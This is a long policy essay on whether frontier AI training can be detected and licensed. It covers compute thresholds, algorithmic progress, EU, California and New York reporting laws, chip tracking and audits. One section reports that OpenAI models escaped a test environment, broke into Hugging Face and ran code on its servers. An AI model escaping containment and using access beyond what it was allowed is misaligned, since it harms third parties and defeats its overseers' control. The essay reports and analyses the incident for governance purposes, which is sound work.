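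Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks only when given budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million. AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in a skilled human's time, that a model completes with 80 per cent reliability. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the newest models' horizon on cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14.

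Compute thresholds count only training, so they completely miss gains from extra inference. Using OpenAI's published results, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If the same relationship holds for smaller increases, AISI's twentyfold larger budget would be worth about 400 times more reinforcement learning.

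Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees that more inference is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already sometimes do. It also points out that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible that no amount of inference would, and that there is little data on how it scales. So a developer can't entirely replace training with inference.

Inference also uses compute each time, which limits how much anyone can do unnoticed. At about 10^20 operations for a 50-million-token task, a million such tasks need 10^26 operations, the same as the large training run. Doing them all within 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s and a building that satellites can find. But a single H100 can do one task in three days, and one successful cyberattack may be all the user wants. The limit on mass use is also weakening, since the cost of reaching any given level of capability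 is falling quickly, according to Epoch AI.

### Could the EU notice an unreported modification?

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

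Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. Reaching the threshold in 90 days takes about 1,100 H100s in the first case and about 11 in the second. Neither would be visible from outside. The $92 project would have to be 500 times larger to reach the lower threshold. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't settle whether a series of smaller modifications counts together toward the threshold.

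The rule applies only to models on the EU market, which makes it easier to find whoever modified a model. A company selling a model has to tell customers about it, just as a radio station has to reach listeners. The Commission then needs to know which model the company started from and how much compute it added.

Cursor's Composer 2 shows how such facts come out. Cursor had used about three times as much compute as the original Kimi model, which is nine times the EU's one-third threshold, but its launch announcement in March 2026 didn't mention Kimi. An outside developer spotted an internal identifier in the software's responses, according to Particle News, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi's own employees. The share of compute became known because a Cursor vice-president stated it. Cursor's use of Kimi was authorised and the Commission couldn't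 yet impose fines, so this isn't a breach. But if Cursor had removed the identifier and kept quiet about its compute, its use of Kimi might have stayed unknown for much longer.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cloud bills would be good evidence of how much compute a modifier used, but a company that trained on its own chips would hold the only records. Businesses that build on a model can also complain to the Commission about its provider, though they seldom know how much compute went into the model.

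The rule doesn't cover most modifications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without heavy paperwork. But a small modification can matter a great deal. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that fine-tuning can improve a model's capabilities or weaken its safety features, and that this can make rules for the original developers ineffective.

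The original provider may never hear of such a change, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell it. Orrick advises providers to include reporting requirements and audit rights in their licences, which suits a company with a few commercial licensees. The provider of an open model could lose the Act's open-source exemptions by adding conditions on modification, and it couldn't enforce a reporting requirement against people who downloaded the weights anonymously.

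## Is the compute needed for dangerous or frontier AI falling out of sight?

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. AI companies usually keep such figures secret, and outsiders had guessed higher. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, on how companies could slow down together. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, announced the figure the same day, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

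Satellites could still spot the site of a 90-day run of just under 10^26 FLOP, which would be about three times as large as the smallest they reliably find. A 90-day run below about 3 × 10^25 FLOP would fit into a site they may miss. Anthropic said that many of its models took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP but gave no figures, so some may already be below 3 × 10^25. The disclosure matters sooner for laws that start at 10^26 FLOP, because those models are already below that threshold, which Anthropic wants to lower to 10^25.

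Kaplan also thinks that better algorithms might in future let a developer stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run and without deliberately slowing its research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported McCandlish as saying that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Other companies' models may well have used more compute.

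### What the disclosure means for monitoring

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed agreements that depend on watching compute. One of them, Plan A, would make new algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If a smaller cluster is enough, publishing the algorithms also helps whoever runs an unmonitored one. Another user concluded that covert projects are easier than Plan A's designers had modelled, so a pause couldn't last as long.

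Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and so may Opus 5.5. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods have cut the requirement to a third. Matching Fable 5 would then still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large model, whose training the company has postponed to January 2027, to need about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

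These are an outsider's guesses. The disclosure had just led Nesov to halve an estimate for the Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. But Anthropic's statement covers only released models. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased ones, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above any the company sells.

### How fast does the compute for a fixed capability fall?

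Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean that developers reach the same capability with less training compute, through better methods or better data. The standard estimate, from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, is that the compute needed fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds the same rate by tracking the falling price of running models that anyone can download and removing the part due to cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

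Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the rate at about six times a year. They first had to place old and new models on one scale, since a test that is hard for one generation is trivial for the next. Their formula for the score of model *m* on test *b* is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α measures how sharply scores rise around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests gave GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65.

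The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, it measures how quickly the least training compute used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across levels is 16-fold per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The paper favors the median because a few levels with very steep falls pull the average up.

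The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. Epoch AI's standard figure counts only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the large gains developers have since made through reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, according to Faisal. An estimate based on pretraining would rate the three as equal. The gains from reinforcement learning also required compute.

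MIRI also measures only catching up to existing capabilities. A follower knows that the result is possible, can read about some of the methods, and can distil a stronger model's answers. The first developer to reach a capability has none of these advantages. Epoch AI's older estimate is of little use for judging followers.

Part of the higher rate may be an illusion. If developers tune newer models for well-known tests, or the questions leak into the training data, a small model can match an older, larger one's score without being as capable in practice. But the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also leaves out closed models whose training compute nobody can estimate well, and describes this omission as likely to make the measured rate too low.

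MIRI forecast that the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 20 over the year ahead, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor would be between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the compute needed falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more.

A regulator worried about cyberattacks would want to know how fast the compute needed to carry them out is falling, and none of these studies gives that rate. Ho and colleagues reduce each model's capabilities to a single number and note that companies specialise. Claude models, for example, do better on a coding test than their number predicts and worse on a test that uses images.

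### How soon would a run fit into a small site?

Write C for the compute a capability needs today, S for what a site can deliver, and r for the factor by which the requirement falls each year. The time until the run fits into the site, in years, is

t = log(C / S) / log(r).

A 10-megawatt site with 10,000 H100s delivers about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, C / S is 3.3, so if the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, t is 1.1 years, or 13 months. The table gives the waiting time for smaller sites and faster rates.

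| Site | 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s (10 MW) | 13 months | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 H100s (1 MW) | 38 months | 23 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 100 H100s (0.1 MW) | 63 months | 39 months | 25 months | 17 months |

The bottom row describes a site that uses as much power as a mid-size commercial customer, but it assumes that today's rates will last for up to five years. The last two columns apply only to capabilities that another developer has already reached. The waiting time starts when the first developer reaches the capability, so it may be nearly over for a model that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2025. A developer willing to train for 290 days doesn't have to wait.

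The calculation also assumes that an algorithm saves as much in a small run as in a large one, but many save less in a small one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company runs the 2026 algorithms on only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 algorithms could match the result with 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain is 2.5 times. If efficiency grew 2.5 times a year instead of 3, the first wait in the table would be 16 months instead of 13. Davidson thinks corrections of this kind are probably small.

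A hidden developer also needs the new algorithms. Leading companies keep many of theirs secret, so a small group may be working with older ones. But finding new algorithms doesn't require a conspicuous site. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 advances behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100s. The requirement is rising, and on current trends the typical advance would take around 1,000 H100s by 2028, but that is only a tenth of the size that satellites reliably find. Barnett counted the compute in published papers, which leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale, so advances take more compute than these figures show.

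### Better chips and several sites

A site's power use limits what it can compute, so more efficient chips let the same building train a larger model. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 400 watts. The H100, from 2022, does about 990 trillion on 700 watts, and the B200, from 2024, about 2,500 trillion on 1,000 watts. Computation per watt tripled in four years, or grew about 1.3 times a year. If algorithms improve three times a year, these chip gains cut the wait for the 10-megawatt site from 13 months to 11. If algorithms improve six times a year, the gains cut it from 8 months to 7.

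Nvidia's Rubin chips may shorten it further. According to Nesov's reply to backslashN, they do 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, compared with twice as fast on older chips. But the newest chips are also the easiest for an authority to track from the factory.

A developer could also divide a run among several sites, so that each building is smaller. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a 30 per cent increase in cost when they considered a divided run. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would then need about 42,000 H100s instead of 32,000, and these would fit into five sites of about 8 megawatts each. Satellites are therefore already unreliable for detecting a divided run of 10^26 FLOP, even without further progress in algorithms.

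Large companies train this way between their own data centres. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across more than one data centre. Those sites were large and connected by Google's own fast network. Training over ordinary internet connections is at an earlier stage. In 2024, the public project INTELLECT-1 trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. By the 6*ND* formula, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1,700 times less than 10^26. The gap has probably narrowed in the two years since. Barnett warns that progress in this kind of training could seriously challenge rules that limit runs above a certain size.

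Algorithmic progress and growing chip sales both make it easier for a developer to hide from an authority that counts chips. Dividing a run doesn't, because the total stays the same or goes up. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's stock grows as fast and the number of chips needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the share of the stock a violator needs shrinks 7.5-fold a year. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes 0.16 per cent of the stock today. In a year, a model of the same capability would take 0.02 per cent, and an authority would have to account for 99.98 per cent of all chips to rule it out by tracing alone.

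### The companies keep getting bigger

The leading developers are becoming easier to see. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, and it has committed about $50 billion for 2026 (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). Anthropic's draft share prospectus describes computing commitments that could reach $750 billion over the coming years (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

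Very little of this money goes to the final training run of any one model. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.4 per cent of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. Most of the money goes to experiments, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and answering customers' requests. So a company can have enormous and obvious data centres even if each of its training runs would fit in a modest one.

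Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's data centres have computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips. The campus that OpenAI's partners are building for it in Abilene, Texas, is large enough for authorities to find without satellites. Its planned capacity is about 1.2 gigawatts, slightly more than a large nuclear reactor supplies to the grid.

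Spending can't grow fourfold a year for very long. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic's contracts to argue that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first thing that stops this growth. Existing sites would remain after a slowdown, and algorithms would probably continue to improve.

Most of the world's AI computing power is probably outside the frontier companies, as the title of Epoch AI's article suggests. Many cloud companies and other businesses therefore operate known sites where a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP would be a small part of the load.

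### How far behind would a hidden developer be?

Developing AI with a given capability becomes harder to detect every year because better algorithms let smaller sites reach it. The frontier also advances, because the leading company can use the same improvements on many more chips. How far a hidden developer trails the leader therefore depends on how large the leader's training runs are.

Suppose the leader trains its next model with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, as Nesov guesses for Anthropic, while a hidden 10-megawatt site has equally good algorithms. The leader's run is 50 times larger than the site can manage in 90 days. By the formula above, the site would match that model after 3.6 years if the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, or after 2.2 years if it falls by a factor of six. If leaders instead keep their runs to 10^26 FLOP, as Kaplan thinks possible, the lag shrinks to 13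 months at the slower rate or 8 months at the faster one. The lag would be longer if the leader kept its best algorithms secret.

Researchers disagree about how much the size of a training run still matters. Epoch AI's older study found that better algorithms had contributed about half as much to progress as more compute had. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms now account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress, with larger training runs and more spending on data making up the rest. The sharp improvement in Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 could support either view. Anthropic credits its researchers' discoveries, while *Over eight months of progress in two* names a larger training run as another likely cause.

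Staying in the lead also takes compute for research. A single advance may need only a few chips, but a company that hopes to find the next dozen has to try many ideas that fail and then test the promising ones in large runs. A hidden developer with 10,000 chips could do some of this, but it would be competing with companies that have over a hundred times as many, so it would do better to copy their advances.

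A model two years behind the leaders may still be dangerous, because a model that can plan a serious cyberattack can do so whether or not better models exist. But the delay gives defenders time to use the same capability first, for example to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. With a 13-month delay, they might repair the most important systems, but hospitals and small firms often run software that is many years old.

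## Can the law make AI development visible through reports and audits?

Frontier AI companies are publicly known, so governments can order them to report what they are building. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring such reports. Under each law, the developer writes the report, much as a bank fills in its own call report.

### What developers have to reveal

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that the model will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Advance notice matters because large sites can reach the threshold quickly. If every chip at Colossus 2 trained one model, the site would pass 10^25 FLOP in about six hours, and a notice sent two weeks later might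 describe a finished model.

The American state laws start at 10^26 FLOP and put heavier duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Models covered | What the developer must reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, on the EU market | The model's existence, its risks and serious incidents | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Safety plans, a report on each new model, and serious incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
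| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Broadly the same, but incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

These laws don't limit entry, because a developer that reports doesn't have to wait for permission. But they would give a licensing authority a list of likely applicants.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, less than 1 per cent of the $140 million it costs to rent the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The EU's maximum fine would be $900 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion, but only €15 million for a start-up with no revenue. The Commission can also fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Without that power, a company could be better off lying than not answering.

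### How a developer that stays silent would be noticed

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody notified it, but it first has to learn that the model exists. In November 2026, several civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

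The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received one, and most were not already in informal contact with the office. The office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build products on another company's model.

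A company that sold a powerful model in Europe without notifying anyone would therefore probably hear from the AI Office before long, because customers would know about the model and rivals that had complied would have a reason to complain. The Commission could then demand the training records. But a developer that keeps its model for its own use has no customers or rivals to report it. It may not be breaking the law either, because the Act defines a provider as somebody who puts a model on the EU market.

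### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and ran code on 41 of its servers. OpenAI staff had noticed models reaching the open internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call let the test continue. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report, as described in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

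OpenAI disclosed the breach itself. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to tell the EU. Constantin doubts that the reporting rules cover the model that did most of the work in the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

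California's disclosure rules did not cover the breach, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). IT之家 reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blamed the 10^26 FLOP threshold. But he also said that Anthropic can't know how much compute its rivals use, and OpenAI has not said that its models fell below the threshold.

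OpenAI's own proposal for changing the law suggests a different gap. In August it asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. SB 53's current reporting requirement mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. The breach injured nobody, so a lower compute threshold alone might not have made OpenAI report it.

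### Would a threshold of 10^25 FLOP help?

Anthropic described the 10^26 FLOP threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to extend coverage to more models from Anthropic than from most other companies.

A threshold ten times lower would cover a given capability for longer, but how much longer depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the compute needed for that capability falls threefold a year, the extra coverage lasts 2.1 years. At a sixfold rate it lasts 1.3 years, and at MIRI's median rate of 16-fold, ten months. The EU already uses a threshold of 10^25 and has put it under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

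A lower threshold also extends the reporting duty to training runs at sites too small for satellites to find reliably. It would bring in more reports from honest companies without making dishonest ones easier to find.

### Licensing in practice in the United States

The American federal government has no reporting law like California's, but in the summer of 2026 it gained a good deal of control over releases. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out the sequence:

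- In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking.
- On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for frontier models. It disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".
- On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a sister model, Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw both from the public.
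- On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only, because the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) says Anthropic got its models back on the market on 1 July. It also says the administration's framework gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The administration finished the framework in early August and has kept it secret.

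Analysts call this licensing because a company that wants to release a frontier model now waits for the government's approval, regardless of the order's wording. OpenAI formally agreed to the delay, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank critical of the president, but Lawfare's analysis reached much the same conclusion. The center also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

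Officials did this without having to find any developers, because Anthropic had announced Mythos and OpenAI had shown the government its plans. The control also takes effect at release, so it would not affect a developer that trained a model quietly and did not release it.

### Seeing developers through their cloud suppliers

Developers that rent chips leave a record with the owner. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The older export controls had not stopped Chinese developers from using Nvidia chips located in other countries.

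A data centre operator has to know who its customers are and how much computing they use to tell whether it needs a licence. Access to these data centres seems to matter to Chinese developers. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

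The rule relies on data centre operators to report customers they earn money from. A customer can also hide its nationality by renting through a company registered in another country. Because the rule depends on the customer's nationality, it gives officials no information about a developer from anywhere else who rents the same chips for the same training run.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models. The department had not finished the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement.

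### Regulating companies instead of models

Training compute is getting harder to define as well as to observe. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include compute used to generate synthetic training data, or compute from a run that failed and restarted from an earlier point. They also ask how to treat a small model whose design was found using a larger, regulated model. Lawmakers could answer each question, but states might answer differently, and developers would arrange their training to stay just below the compute threshold.

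Their example of a model below the threshold is OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024. This small model used more computing on each answer and beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

They argue that a law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would be worse, because a developer could avoid regulation by not testing for those abilities. Governments currently rely on developers to look for them.

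Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest applying the law to the company. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could then extend to company practices, such as how a company guards its algorithmic secrets, vets its staff or uses a model internally. Banks and insurers already face rules of this kind.

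Anthropic's December disclosure strengthens the case for using a spending threshold, because the company's spending is far above $1 billion however one counts it, even though most of its 2026 models fall below 10^26 FLOP. Spending is also easier to observe than FLOP, since auditors check it and suppliers record the same payments as income.

The test's weakness is that it exempts small developers. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour costs about $175 million, so the hidden 10-megawatt site described in the previous section could operate openly with no obligations to the regulator. Goodhart and his colleagues accepted a similar gap in finance because a small firm can fail without a rescue. That reasoning applies to AI only if small developers can't build anything very dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose their test as the only form of regulation, and a government could combine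 it with a compute threshold for developers the test doesn't cover.

### Logging every GPU-hour

A company's total spending doesn't show what its chips are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record how they use their chips, so that outsiders could tell whether a promised slowdown was happening.

Each company would keep a database of all the computing it uses, measured in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). An entry for a research job would record its owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. An entry for a customer's request would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trained on the exchange. The company would convert the GPU-hours to H100-equivalents and, partly with AI and partly by hand, separate the work that makes models more capable from the rest.

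It would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. In the proposal's example, a company at full speed uses 66 per cent of its computing to improve capabilities. After a slowdown, it uses 20 per cent for that and 51 per cent to serve customers. Its chips stay busy and keep earning money, which makes a slowdown easier for the company to accept.

The disclosure would also describe about 30 projects that the company classed as harmless, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing they used. If 10 per cent of the computing classed as harmless were really capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96 per cent of the time. If 2 per cent were, the chance would be 45 per cent. A reader would still have to recognise the project as capabilities work from its description.

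Dean and Larsen say the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They worry most about evasions such as using chips outside the count and misclassifying capabilities work, neither of which requires an outright lie. They estimate that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. This is the designers' own estimate and does not come from a trial.

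Whether 6 per cent is good enough depends on the purpose. If it means 6 per cent of all the company's computing, a declared 20 per cent might really be 26 per cent, still far below 66 per cent. It would be useless for enforcing a ban on large runs, because 6 per cent of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents is about 100,000, enough for 10^26 FLOP in a month.

Like Alpha's record of its cash, the log has to be checked against a second record. Cloud suppliers' bills could provide one for rented chips. For chips that a company owns, an auditor would need purchase records and readings from the site. Dean and Larsen also want the disclosures made in documents that carry real liability, such as financial filings, partly because a chief executive who signs them would want the staff to get them right.

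### What invited outsiders can tell the public

Some AI companies already give outside evaluators access to internal models and data. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk report in the first half of 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Anthropic later gave METR about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies supply access and tokens.

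Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication, and according to the report, it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't judge which is right without seeing it.

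The access was still worth having because it revealed a disagreement that the public would not otherwise have heard about. METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. According to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

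Bank examiners keep most of what they find confidential too, but they work for the state, can demand any file and can act on what they find. METR saw what Anthropic agreed to show it, and it can't order the company to do anything. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organisations with access comparable to that of its own risk staff, but it can withdraw that promise. The European Commission has more power, since it can demand access to a model and fine a provider that refuses. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen.

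### Employees who report

Of these sources, only employees and other insiders are likely to expose a developer that has told the authorities nothing. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff whose job involves managing the risk of serious incidents, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel for them. Other employees have less protection. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since 2 August 2026.

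The value of such laws depends on how many people know about a secret project. If each insider had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 100 insiders would have an 87 per cent chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 insiders a 33 per cent chance. The real odds are probably lower, because the project's leaders would choose people they trusted, and a government could threaten insiders with prison. Training runs that need fewer chips also need fewer people.

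A report also has to reach somebody who acts on it, as the SEC's handling of the complaints about Madoff showed. The agency has since begun to pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases, which rewards them for risking their careers. California and the EU protect AI whistleblowers but don't pay them.

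## Do licensing precedents transfer only while frontier development stays conspicuous?

Proposals for AI licences draw on older regimes. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses aircraft certification as a model for approving designs, medicine approval for checking each stage of development, and reactor licensing for preventing accidents. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) suggests that regulators could license the data centre, the training and the release separately. Microsoft might then hold the data centre licence, and OpenAI the licences to train a model there and sell it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists registration and reporting as a separate building block, because regulators need to see development before they can enforce anything. It treats licensing as one option for enforcement.

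A comparison with the four regulated activities shows that AI development, unlike airliners, reactors and prescription medicines, can sometimes be useful without becoming publicly visible.

| Activity | What outsiders can find | Innocent look-alikes | What hiding costs | Who else notices | When the authority finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Every power station, though Syria's much smaller reactor went unrecognised for years | Few | Far more than a company could bear | Builders, fuel suppliers, grid operators | Years before start-up |
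| Broadcasting | Any station with a wide audience | Almost none | The audience | Licensed stations, pilots | Soon after a complaint |
| Banking | Nothing physical | Many lawful lenders | Insured deposits and access to payments | Depositors, other banks | When the operator looks for customers |
| Drug-making | Poppy and coca fields, but few laboratories | Ordinary chemical work, millions of parcels | Little, for synthetic drugs | Customers, who rarely report it | Often after the drugs have sold |
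| Large training runs | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Several hundred large data centres, perhaps over 1,000 | Slower or more expensive training | Builders, utilities, chip suppliers, staff | A year or more ahead at a new site, possibly too late at an existing one |
| Fine-tuning | Almost nothing | Any computer with a good chip | Almost nothing | A cloud company, if the developer rents chips | Perhaps never |
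| Inference | Only large services | Any computer with a good chip | Almost nothing on one's own computer | The provider, if it hosts the model | At once for the provider, otherwise perhaps after harm |

Above about 10 megawatts, a training run resembles a reactor. Below that, it has more in common with a fentanyl laboratory.

### The argument from size

The argument against relying on the precedents is that an entry limit works only if the authority finds those who enter without a licence, and that authorities find frontier developers by the size of their sites. If both claims are true, the limit will work only as long as developers need sites that large.

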